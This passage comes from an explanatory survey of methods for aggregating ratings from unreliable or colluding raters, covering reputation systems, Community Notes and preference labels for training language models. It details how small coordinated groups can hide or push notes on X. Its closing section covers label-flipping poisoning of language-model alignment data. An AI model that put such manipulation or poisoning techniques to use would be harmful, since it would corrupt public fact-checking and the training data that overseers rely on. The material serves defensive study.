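A single wrong trusted label can ruin the procedure. Perfect raters all give the right answer, so if the collector mislabels a test item, the procedure dismisses all of them and keeps only bad raters. A collector who is wrong 2% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 30 labels. The risk may be higher, because contested items include the ones that are hard for everyone. The procedure needs so few trusted labels that it would make sense to have several experts check each one.

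*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) avoids the need for an expert by taking majority votes on a small set of items and treating the results as true. This is reasonable if most raters are usually right, but if a majority colluded, the method would treat their answers as true.

The model also assumes that each rater always gives the same answer to the same item, so unlike Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem, it doesn't cover adversaries who adapt. The collector therefore has to keep the test items hidden, which is hard when every new rater gets the same ones.

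Finally, the class of rules must contain one that is right about every item. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so one can usually find a rule that matches the training data. But more flexible classes require more examples, and for such networks the formula gives numbers too large to be useful.

### Weighting or auditing raters instead

Methods published since 2024 use trusted labels in ways that tolerate honest mistakes better. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) estimates each rater's accuracy from a small set of expert labels, then gives more weight to accurate raters. An occasional mistake slightly lowers a good rater's weight but doesn't get the rater dismissed. Like Dawid-Skene estimation, the method assumes that raters make errors independently and offers no guarantee against collusion.

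Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against discarding weak raters when many trusted labels are available. Even raters who are usually wrong can help, since the collector can reverse their answers, as Dawid-Skene estimation does. Li tested this with panels of AI judges that chose the better of two answers, and used half of each dataset as trusted labels. On a benchmark with 174 judges, keeping only the best five roughly doubled a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, from 0.006 to 0.013.

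This is consistent with the case for removal. Li measured how well the combined judgments expressed uncertainty, and found that before calibration, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. The judges' biases were also stable enough to learn from the trusted half, but an adversary's might not be.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) makes no assumption about the quality of the cheap labels, which may come from a crowd or an AI model. Each label comes with an uncertainty score. An expert checks a random sample, and the collector uses the results to set the highest uncertainty cutoff that keeps the total error from exceeding ε. The expert then labels every item at or above the cutoff, and the other items keep their cheap labels.

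The guarantee holds even if the scores are misleading, because the random checks reveal confident mistakes, but the expert must label more items when the cheap labels are bad. Suppose the scores are useless and 20% of the cheap labels are wrong. To keep the total error at 5%, the collector can accept at most a quarter of them, and the expert must label the rest. If an adversarial majority makes 80% of the labels wrong, the expert must label about 94% of the collection. The expert's work grows with the number of items, while the method of Awasthi and colleagues needs the same few dozen trusted labels for any number of items.

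A collector who wants only an overall estimate, such as the share of answers that people would approve of, can use fewer expert labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI judgments with random human checks and lets the collector stop at any time. In its experiments, which targeted 500 to 1,500 human labels, the estimates remained valid even when all the AI judges failed together on about 8% of the items. Poor judges made the estimates less precise but didn't bias them. Random checks protect an average in this way, but they don't show which unchecked labels are wrong.

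## Reputation systems in which each user's own experience is the check

When most raters are unreliable, the methods described so far need someone to label a few items correctly before they can settle on one answer. A restaurant site can get this check from its customers, who follow a recommendation, eat the meal and find out whether it was good. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proves that such feedback lets a group of honest users do nearly as well as if they had known from the start whom to ignore, even when most of the other users are manipulators.

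In the thesis *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, Christiano (2017) describes an algorithm that learns to recommend well-reviewed merchants in an online marketplace. If a merchant pays for good reviews, the algorithm meets its objective but harms customers. Sites respond by looking for suspicious accounts and keeping their ranking methods secret. In the conference version of *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares this approach to cryptography before it had a theory of security.

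### The guarantee for honest users

In each round, one user considers one item, such as a restaurant, and accepts or declines it. Declining gives a payoff of 0. Accepting gives a payoff between −ρ and ρ, which the user observes and reports to everyone. Honest users follow the protocol and report truthfully, while the others may report anything and may coordinate. An item's quality can change from round to round.

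Manipulators can report any payoff they like, so the total reported payoff is meaningless. Christiano counts only what honest users receive. Take any group *H* made up of some honest users and some items, for example all the restaurants those users enjoy on average. The benchmark, OPT(*H*), is the total payoff the users would have received by accepting those items and no others. Regret is the amount by which their actual payoff falls short of this. The theorem says that, on average over the protocol's random choices,

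payoff(*H*) ≥ OPT(*H*) − O(ρ∛(*NT*²)),

where *N* is the number of users and items together and *T* is the number of rounds. This holds for every group *H* at the same time, so the protocol doesn't need to know α or which users are honest. Two groups with opposite tastes are both covered.

Suppose there are far more people than restaurants, so that *N* is roughly the number of people, and each person makes *k* decisions. If a share α of the people are honest, the average regret of an honest person is at most about ρ*k*^(2/3)/α, however large the site is. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.2, the bound on average loss per decision is 5/*k*^(1/3), ignoring constants. It falls to 0.1 after 125,000 decisions per person, which is more restaurant meals than anyone eats in a lifetime.

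Christiano expects that a better analysis could reduce the regret to about ρ√(*NT*), which would lower the number to 2,500. No protocol can do better, because some regret comes from luck. If every payoff is a coin flip between −1 and 1, no protocol can gain anything on average, but in hindsight there will always be some group of users and items that happened to do well together.

### How the protocol learns what to accept

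The protocol keeps a probability of acceptance for every pair of user and item, and all of them start at 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. When a user considers an item, accept it with the current probability for that pair.
2. If the user accepts, divide the reported payoff by that probability, so that pairs the protocol rarely tries still count fully on average.
3. Use all the reports so far to choose an adjustment, which raises the probability for some pairs and lowers it for others.
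4. Apply the adjustment to the whole table.

An adjustment moves a probability at most about a quarter of the way toward 1 or 0, so a probability of 0.8 can rise to about 0.85 or fall to about 0.6. Each adjustment comes from sorting the users and items into three classes, so one user's bad meal can also lower the probabilities for similar users. There are 3^*N* possible sortings. Christiano avoids trying them all by using semidefinite programming, a form of optimization that works with a table of pairwise relationships.

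The proof considers a fixed adjustment that moves the users in *H* a quarter of the way toward accepting exactly the items in *H* and leaves everyone else's probabilities alone. If the group fell 100 points short of its benchmark, this adjustment would have earned it about 25 more points. But the learning method guarantees that no fixed adjustment would have done much better than the ones it made, so the shortfall must be small.

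The manipulators' reports have little effect on this comparison. The adjustment doesn't change what users outside *H* accept, so their reports, true or false, add nearly the same amount to both sides. The manipulators can still slow the learning, which is why the regret grows with *N*.

The cube root comes from a compromise in choosing the learning rate, ε. A low rate takes longer to find good adjustments, which adds about ρ*N*/ε to the loss. A high rate makes the probabilities fluctuate and forces the protocol to keep trying bad items, which adds about ρ√ε × *T*. The two terms are equal when ε is (*N*/*T*)^(2/3), where each is ρ∛(*NT*²). In the example with 125,000 decisions per person, honest users would accept the worst restaurants at least 2% of the time.

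### Choosing among many rules

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives a better bound when users learn more from each decision. Its *M* "experts" are decision rules, not trusted raters. For example, they could be a mail service's million candidate spam filters. After reading a message, a user knows which filters would have classified it correctly, including those the service didn't use, and can post these results on a public board. Spammers with accounts can post false results.

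Each filter gets a loss between −1 and 1 on each message. The benchmark is now the total loss the honest users would have incurred with the single filter that turned out best for them. For any group *H* of honest users, the regret is at most on the order of √(*T*(log *M* + *N*)). If the honest users are a minority α of all users and make the same share of the decisions, the bound tightens to about √(*k*(log *M*/|*H*| + log(1/α))) per honest user.

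The table shows the bounds for a service with 10,000 users and a million filters after each user has received 100 messages, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

| Share of honest users | Regret if each learns alone | Regret with Christiano's algorithm | Regret if honest users knew each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 13 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 37 | 17 | 1.7 |

With 20% honest users, the algorithm's regret averages 0.13 per message. This average falls to 0.013 after 10,000 messages because total regret grows only with the square root of the number of messages.

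The term log(1/α) comes from not knowing whom to trust. If the users fall into 1/α separate groups, a new user has to work out which group to follow. Christiano points out that the user loses about √(*k* log(1/α)) in doing so, even if all the other users have already been sorted into their groups. Cooperation therefore helps only if there are far fewer groups than filters. With 1,000 filters and one honest user in a thousand, there can be 1,000 groups, so picking a group is as hard as picking a filter.

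One way to solve the problem would be to make a copy of each filter for every possible set of honest users, but 10,000 users have 2^10,000 subsets. Christiano's algorithm instead learns separately, for each filter, which users it should serve. It gives each filter an overall weight, and each pair of filter and user a relevance between 0 and 1:

1. For each filter, multiply its overall weight by its relevance to the current user.
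2. Pick a filter at random in proportion to these products.
3. After the user posts the results, compare each filter's loss with the average loss of the filters, weighted by the same products.
4. Raise a filter's relevance to this user if it did better than that average, and lower it if it did worse.
5. Change the filter's overall weight in the same direction, but in proportion to its relevance to this user.

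Suppose one spam filter is good and another lets spam through, but false reports have given the bad filter an overall weight of 0.9 and the good one 0.1. An honest user's own reports have set the relevance of the bad filter to 0.01 and of the good one to 0.99. Multiplying weight by relevance gives 0.009 for the bad filter and 0.099 for the good one, so this user gets the good filter 92% of the time. The good filter has become almost irrelevant to the spammers, and their complaints no longer affect its weight.

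The relevance scores make each filter do nearly as well as if it had served only the users in *H*, with a loss of at most about √(*TN*). No filter can beat the algorithm's own choices by more than about √(*T* log *M*) over the messages where the filter was relevant. The proof adds these two limits to show that the best filter for *H* can beat the algorithm by at most about √(*TN*) + √(*T* log *M*).

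Even a manipulator who behaves well for months to gain influence and then starts lying can do only limited damage before the relevance scores adjust.

Christiano's thesis improves the bound when the service knows which users are friends. The bound then depends mainly on the share of honest users' friends who are dishonest, which is probably much smaller than the share of all accounts that are dishonest. This helps only if each user has a fairly large number of friends. Manipulators who persuade many honest people to befriend them would weaken the protection.

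### Why there is no need for a trusted rater

The impostor argument applies to methods that must return a single answer, but a recommendation system can give each group a different one. If half the users say that one set of restaurants is good and the other half name a different set, the system can recommend to each group the restaurants it named, without deciding who is lying.

A new user may not know which group to follow but will find out after a few meals. Impostors can copy how honest users write reviews, but they can't change how a meal tastes to the user. Each user's own reports therefore serve as the trusted labels that a collector uses to choose from a short list. In the 2016 item-selection theorem, by contrast, one collector supplied all the trusted ratings.

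### Earlier work on collaborative recommendations

*Tell Me Who I Am* (Alon, Awerbuch and colleagues, 2008; first presented in 2006) had already used people's own experience in this way. Each user has a fixed like or dislike for each of *m* objects, discovers it only by trying the object, and posts the result on a shared board. If 2,000 people with identical tastes could identify one another, they could cover 10,000 objects by trying five each. The paper proves that they can come close to this without knowing who shares their tastes. If a group makes up a constant share of all *n* users, each member can predict nearly all their own preferences after a number of trials that grows only as a power of log *n*. The number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the largest disagreement within the group.

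One of the paper's building blocks is a way for a user to choose among several candidate lists of preferences. The user tries an object on which the candidates disagree, drops any candidate that has been wrong more than *D* times, and repeats. If at least one of *L* candidates has no more than *D* errors, this takes at most *L*(*D* + 1) trials, regardless of the number of objects. For five candidates and *D* = 10, the limit is 55 trials.

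In 2005, Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg studied users who repeatedly choose among resources whose quality may change, while some of the other users lie. Christiano explains that, in their method, each user learns to pick a good resource or to copy one other user, who may in turn be copying someone else. Awerbuch and Kleinberg assume that honest users who try the same resource at the same time can expect the same quality. Christiano names their work as the inspiration for the 2014 model, which drops this assumption but covers only the decision whether to accept a proposed item, not which item is best.

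Some later work assumes an honest majority. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) guarantees that a network of cooperating agents learns faster than agents working alone if each agent has at least 3*f* + 1 neighbors, where *f* is an upper limit on the number of dishonest agents. This means that fewer than a third of any agent's neighbors can be dishonest.

### No common answer for everyone

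None of these results produces a single list of good restaurants that the site could publish. Honest users and impostors each get recommendations that suit their own reports, and the output doesn't show which set is true. A data collector who needs labels for 10,000 photographs can therefore use the system only by taking part in it and checking photographs personally.

Even for the honest users, the guarantee covers only the group's total payoff, so some members may do much worse than the average. Christiano notes that the 2014 protocol filters proposals and doesn't search for the best option, so a payoff of 0 has to represent whatever the user would otherwise have done. A good film should get a negative payoff if the user would otherwise have watched a great one.

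The guarantee also gets weaker as accounts become easier to open. Each fake account can add about ρ*k*^(2/3) to the honest users' total regret, so an attacker who can open a million accounts can make the bound useless. Manipulators can also inflate *T* by reporting many interactions among themselves. Christiano suggests making new users pay a deposit that covers the damage they could do and returning it if their interactions go well.

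Computing power is another obstacle. The 2014 protocol uses a table with 3*N* rows and 3*N* columns, which comes to nine trillion entries for a million users. The 2016 algorithm stores a number for every pair of user and filter, or ten billion numbers in the example above.

### When users cannot judge quality in time

The spam filter example depends on users seeing how every option would have done, whereas diners see only the restaurant they chose. Seeing only the chosen option is enough when the choice is between accepting and declining, but Christiano proves in the thesis that it isn't enough when there are many options and quality can differ from user to user and over time. Suppose there are 100 restaurants and each user makes 50 choices. An adversary can arrange the payoffs so that users are disappointed at least half the time, even though a sizeable group of them would have been happy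 every time at one restaurant that none of them tried. Other people's reports barely help until each user has made about as many choices as there are restaurants.

Delayed reports cause a different problem, because the 2014 protocol assumes that each report arrives before the next user decides. A new online merchant could take 1,000 orders before the first parcel is due and cheat every customer. Christiano shows that with *b* interactions at once, the protocol's regret can grow in proportion to *b*. A better protocol might reduce this to log *b*, but in some cases no protocol can reduce it further.

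Users also need to be able to recover from bad recommendations. The bound grows in proportion to ρ, the largest possible loss, so it is of little use if one bad recommendation can ruin someone. A site can reasonably use this method to learn which restaurants are disappointing, but not which surgeons are dangerous.

In many labeling tasks, the rater never finds out whether the label was right. A student who grades a classmate's essay gets no payoff that depends on the essay's true quality. Someone who takes a useless food supplement and feels better may honestly report that it works, and the protocol would count this as a success. The theorems' guarantees apply to the payoffs that honest users report, so they don't ensure accurate labels when honest users can't tell good items from bad ones.

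## Community Notes: a public rating system under attack

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers, who need little more than a verified phone number to join, write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X promises to show a note publicly if enough volunteers with different points of view find it helpful. X can't count on users' own experience to expose bad notes, because people who read a fact-check on social media rarely find out later whether it was right. It also can't give each group a different answer, because a note either appears under a post or it doesn't. Meta, TikTok and Google have launched similar systems.

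In the pilot version, X picked the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of who gave them. Mohammadi et al. (2026) describe this method as vulnerable to partisan voting. X also publishes its code and rating data, so anyone planning an attack can study both. One of the designers explains in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that a system this open can't simply add up votes.

### How X scores a note

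Like robust rank-one matrix completion and the 2016 nuclear-norm algorithm, X's method looks for a few simple patterns in a mostly blank table of ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the model predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

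Here μ is the average rating on the site, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes that match the rater's politics. The note's intercept, *i*ₙ, is the support that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. A reliable rater in this system is someone whose ratings follow the helpfulness of the notes, after adjusting for viewpoint and generosity.

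X estimates all these numbers together. If the raters' numbers are already known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope is *f*ₙ, and the score is the line's height at the neutral midpoint minus what raters give on average.

Suppose every rater's baseline (μ + *i*ᵤ) is 0.3, group A has a viewpoint of −0.5 and group B has a viewpoint of 0.5. Two notes each get 16 ratings:

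| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from group A | 12 of 12 | 6 of 8 |
| Helpful ratings from group B | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 75% | 75% |
| Slope of the line (*f*ₙ) | −1 | 0 |
| Height at the midpoint | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Score (*i*ₙ) | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A note needs a score of at least 0.40, so only note 2 passes. A hundred more helpful ratings from group A would not change note 1's score.

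The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every score toward zero. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that the penalty works like nine extra ratings that give the note no support, so a note with *k* ratings keeps *k*/(*k* + 9) of its score. Note 2 would need about 72 ratings at the same average to pass, while a note that everyone found helpful would need 12.

As of November 2026, X recalculates the scores every hour from about 1.5 million people's ratings of about three million notes. To appear, a note must score at least 0.40, have a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet several other conditions. Its status locks two weeks after it is written. Since November 2025, a second scoring model has also let X publish notes with fewer ratings. X publishes about one note in nine.

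The score measures approval across viewpoints, not accuracy, so honest partisans can keep an accurate note hidden without coordinating. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analyzed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and concluded that the system leaves too much divisive content without a note.

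### Colluders spread evenly over all notes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's public code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, and the simulation matched raters to notes at random. Colluding raters rated down helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint scale and rated all other notes normally.

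In the best case for the system, colluders who made up about 20% of the raters kept all the helpful notes on the targeted side hidden, without affecting notes on the other side. When the raters were polarized, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of them colluding could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

The reliable fraction α in this simulation is about 80%, well above the 50% that a majority vote needs. But colluders can hide a note by pulling its score below 0.40, which doesn't take a majority. In the example above, two more "not helpful" ratings on note 2, one from each group, would lower its score from 0.45 to 0.37, even though 12 of its 18 raters would still have found it helpful.

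Bad raters who each rated down every helpful note they saw, without coordinating, did even more damage. When they made up about 12% of the crowd, they kept every helpful note hidden, and the few notes that still appeared were all unhelpful. X tries to filter out such raters by discarding the ratings of anyone who agrees with the final outcomes less than two thirds of the time. Truong and colleagues found that this worked well only until bad raters reached about 12%. Beyond that, the bad raters decide the outcomes, so they agree with them often enough to pass the filter. Methods that infer reliability from agreement have the same weakness, but in Community Notes it appears long before bad raters are a majority.

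Bad raters weren't the only source of error. Even with none, the simulated system left 30–40% of the helpful notes unpublished under favorable conditions.

### A small minority overall, a majority on one note

X lets people choose which notes to rate, so real colluders don't spread themselves evenly over all notes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) uses a dataset of 45 million ratings by 412,381 people on 365,431 notes, or about 123 ratings per note. If 1,000 of those people (0.24%) colluded and rated notes at random, an average note would get 0.3 ratings from them. If they all rated the same note, they would supply 1,000 of its 1,123 ratings, or 89%.

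The reliable fraction α describes the whole crowd. It can be used to estimate the share of reliable raters on a particular item only if colluders can't choose which items to rate, as under the random assignment in the 2016 item-selection theorem. Colluders on X can choose, so nearly all the ratings on one note can come from them even when α is 99.8%.

A group often doesn't need to be a majority of a note's raters to influence it. Laprevotte took 10,000 published notes and 10,000 still waiting, and simulated how a few coordinated accounts with an established rating history could affect each one.

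| Coordinated accounts, at most | Published notes they could hide | Waiting notes they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66% | 4% |
| 10 | 83% | 18% |
| 20 | 93% | 67% |

Twenty accounts are about one in 75,000 of X's raters. Hiding a note is much easier than publishing one because most published notes barely pass. X checks scores every hour and accepts a note soon after it reaches 0.40, and the median published note scores 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction. A published note typically has 57 ratings. If raters' baselines are 0.3, the formula above gives a drop to 0.405 after one hostile rating on a note with that score and number of ratings, and to 0.395, below 0.40, after a second.

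These figures describe the core formula, not X's full system. Laprevotte had to rebuild the scorer, left out several of its filters, and reproduced only about 60% of the core scorer's publications. The simulation also leaves out other users' reactions. A published note attracts new ratings, which can reverse a manipulated result.

Notes that few people see may not be corrected, though. Laprevotte identified about 153,000 older notes whose ratings were good enough but too few, and 44% of these notes received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. The same human raters also have more notes to judge because AI accounts now write notes, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes.

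At least one attempt to hide a note this way is well documented. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note under one of its X posts as not helpful. The note had been public but lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but if one in a thousand had complied, they would have outnumbered the raters of an average note. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

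### Faking agreement between opponents

The viewpoint term makes it harder to publish a bad note, because extra support from one side counts for little. But the model estimates people's viewpoints only from their past ratings. A group can therefore build up accounts that appear to disagree with each other, then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus".

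In the example, note 1 failed because group B rejected it, so five more helpful ratings from group A would not have changed the result. If five accounts with a rating history like group B's call it helpful, group B's average rises from 0 to 0.56. The score then rises from 0.20 to 0.48 and the viewpoint factor shrinks from −1 to −0.44, so the note passes both tests.

To measure how many real notes are vulnerable, Selvam and colleagues used X's public data from January 2025. For notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, they calculated how many added ratings each would need to reach a score of 0.40. Fewer than ten were enough for 10.7% of the notes in the lower half, which scored below 0.24.

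That figure assumes that the group has accounts anywhere on the viewpoint scale. It is 7.0% if the accounts cover only the narrower range that the researchers' artificial accounts covered in a simulation. The exposed notes are also far from the worst. Only 1% of the notes in the bottom quarter needed fewer than ten ratings to be lifted, so about one in five in the next quarter did. None of the notes that scored low enough for X to classify them as unhelpful (below −0.05) could be lifted with so few. Some of the exposed notes may even be good ones still waiting for ratings, since "lower-quality" here refers only to the current score.

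The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Suppose all of a note's raters are on the same side and like it. If someone further out on that side then rates it "not helpful", the line the model fits through the ratings gets steeper and higher at the neutral midpoint. The model has no ratings from the other side to correct this, so it predicts approval from that side that nobody on it has expressed.

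Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, and the study deliberately tests only the core formula. X has several other safeguards:

- It looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. Social Media Today reports that X then counts their ratings as if they came from one user.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and asks for more ratings if a note's score drops too far.
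- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

The first two defenses work best against a group that attacks many notes with the same accounts, because each attack makes the pattern easier to see. A group that attacks only one note leaves much less evidence. The third defense adds little protection against accounts that have already established themselves on both sides.

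### Giving more influence to raters who track quality

X's model adjusts for viewpoint but gives all raters the same influence on the score. Goyal and colleagues propose replacing *i*ₙ in the formula with ρᵤ × *i*ₙ, where ρᵤ measures how closely rater *u*'s ratings follow the estimated quality of notes. Every rater starts with a ρ of 1. It falls if their ratings, after the model has adjusted for generosity and viewpoint, have little relation to the notes' estimated quality. It can't go below zero, so the model may ignore a rater but, unlike Dawid-Skene estimation, never reverses their answers.

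Goyal and colleagues show that a simpler approach, trusting the raters whose answers are easiest to predict, backfires. Strict partisans are very predictable, and so are raters who call every note helpful.

To test their model, Goyal and colleagues corrupted the ratings of up to 100,000 of the 172,780 people with at least 50 ratings. A third of the corrupted raters voted purely by viewpoint, a third voted at random and a third always voted "helpful". They then trained the model on these ratings, without labels showing which raters were corrupted. Across 50 such datasets, a random honest rater had a higher ρ than a random corrupted one at least 95.1% of the time (an AUC of at least 0.951).

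The model seems to cope when 58% of the active raters are corrupted, but those corrupted raters were only 24% of all raters. The training data also included 239,601 less active raters, whom the researchers left alone. The reported averages confirm this. The model sets the average ρ of all raters to 1, and the averages for corrupted raters (0.615) and honest ones (1.123) are consistent with that only if the less active raters count as honest. The test is harder when measured by number of ratings, because the active raters gave at least 80% of all ratings, so the corrupted ones supplied about half.

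More importantly, the corrupted raters didn't coordinate. Random voters don't agree with each other, constant voters just look like generous raters, and the viewpoint term already accounts for the partisans. The honest raters were the only large group whose ratings followed a common pattern of quality, so the model could find that pattern even without a clear honest majority. The test didn't include impostors who agreed on a false pattern. Separating the groups also doesn't remove the corrupted raters' influence, since their average ρ was more than half that of the honest raters.

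Goyal and colleagues ran a separate test with artificial ratings, which let them compare the estimates with the notes' true quality. With no bad raters, both models' scores correlated at about 0.95 with true quality. When half of all raters were bad in similar uncoordinated ways, the correlation fell to 0.84 for X's model and 0.90 for theirs.

The improvement was smaller against coordinated attacks. In the largest test, 100 groups of 80 people each gave the lowest rating to 80 popular notes from the other side. The attackers were real accounts with established histories and made up 1.9% of all raters. They moved the targeted notes' scores by about 0.57 standard deviations under X's model and 0.48 under the new one. The paper measures squared shifts, which fell by 31% in this test and by 8% to 39% across group sizes. Goyal and colleagues warn that an attacker could rate honestly to earn a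 high ρ and then use it against a few targets.

Laprevotte suggests adding a second route to publication instead. A note could also appear if its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes that X has already published, and if it would still qualify after one more hostile rating. A single established account could then hide 6% of published notes, down from 24%. But five accounts could get 18% of bad notes published, up from 4%. A stricter version narrows that gap but publishes fewer additional notes.

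### Asking raters chosen at random

To counter synthetic consensus, X limits how much a group gains by choosing which notes to rate. It asks a random sample of contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed, while everyone else can still rate any note. The population-sample filter, which X has deployed, recalculates each note's score from the requested ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't show the note.

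A group can still send all its accounts to one note, but most of those ratings no longer count toward the second score. If X samples 1% of contributors to rate a note, a group needs on average 100 accounts for each one sampled. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of manipulating one note from about $30 to about $3,000, mostly for maintaining accounts.

As with the trusted labels in earlier sections, attackers can't choose which items the sampled raters judge. But X hasn't checked that these raters are reliable. They come from the same pool as everyone else, so random sampling only brings the share of colluders on a note back to their share of the whole pool. That helps a lot if colluders are 0.24% of contributors, but not at all if they are 60%. A collector's own ratings, by contrast, remain useful however bad the crowd is.

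When Truong and colleagues matched raters to notes at random, as ideal sampling would, colluders making up 20% of raters could still suppress every note they targeted. Sampled contributors can also ignore requests to rate, so those who respond may care more about the subject than those who don't.

The filter can stop a note that a group has pushed up, but it doesn't restore one that a group has voted down, even though voting a note down is the easier attack. X could also use the sampled ratings to keep a note public when the sample still supports it. That would give the sampled raters much more power, and there may be too few of them to justify it.

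Laprevotte uses the same sampled ratings as an outside grade for notes that have at least three of them. About 23,000 unpublished notes would have been published under one of two alternative rules but not the other, and only 17% of these had enough ratings to be graded. Three ratings are also weak evidence about a single note. If 80% of contributors would find a note helpful, there is still a 10% chance that at least two of three random raters will not.

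## Preference labels for training language models

Companies that train language models also rely on ratings they can't fully check. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the company uses many thousands of these preference labels to shape the model's behavior. A published note on X typically has dozens of ratings, but most pairs of answers get only one, so a company has much less evidence about which raters to trust.

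### From labels to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these scores to the raters' choices. It assumes that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. The rater picks *y* 73% of the time if it leads by 1 and 88% of the time if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each pair adds a penalty of −ln σ(*g*), where *g* is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. A lead of 2 gives a penalty of 0.13. If someone flips that label, the penalty becomes 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

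The company then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behavior. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) give the ideal result in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. The new probability of each answer is its original probability times e^(*r*/τ), where *r* is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger τ keeps the model closer to its original behavior.

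Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a reward model. Solving the same formula for *r* shows that an answer's score is τ × ln(new probability/original probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry penalty uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels and DPO can use these logarithms as the scores. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the chosen answer's lead is τ × ln 4, or about 1.4τ.

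### One label per pair

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that the usual process treats raters as interchangeable, so one label per pair is considered enough. This covers the most pairs for the money, but Dawid-Skene estimation relies on comparing different raters' labels for the same pair, and here each column of the rating table has only one filled cell. The labels are therefore equally likely whether every rater is perfect or every rater is guessing.

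A reward model can partly make up for raters labeling different pairs, because the pairs share features. If most raters prefer answers that admit uncertainty, the model can predict how a new rater should choose on a pair nobody else has seen. TriTrust-PBRL estimates trust in raters this way, but it needs reliable raters to outnumber adversarial ones.

Companies can also pay for several labels per pair. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use Dawid-Skene estimation on such data and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. They object that ordinary DPO treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. If all five raters are equally reliable, their measure of agreement is 1 for a 5–0 vote, 0.28 for 4–1 and 0.03 for 3–2. However, the training weight computed from this measure is always between one half and 1, so a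 3–2 vote still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Five labels per pair also means a fifth as many pairs for the same budget, and a colluding majority can still mislead Dawid-Skene estimation.

### Swapped choices that raters didn't notice

Asking raters to explain their choices might help catch bad labels. Wu tested something close to this with 50 people recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

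The participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer in its place, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some people may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. In all, 40% showed some sign of awareness, including nine who never objected during the task but described the swaps afterwards. Swaps were also harder to spot because the page didn't show the two answers side by side.

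The experiment shows that a plausible justification is weak evidence that a label records what the rater chose, even when raters have passed the usual screening. All the participants had approval rates of at least 95% on earlier Prolific tasks. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the original choices may have been sound.

Labels can be wrong on a large scale even when no rater is careless. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings. When its maintainers corrected the ratings, the preferred answer changed in nearly half of all examples. The bug had remained for months after the release, until someone inspected the data by hand.

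### What swapped labels do to a reward model

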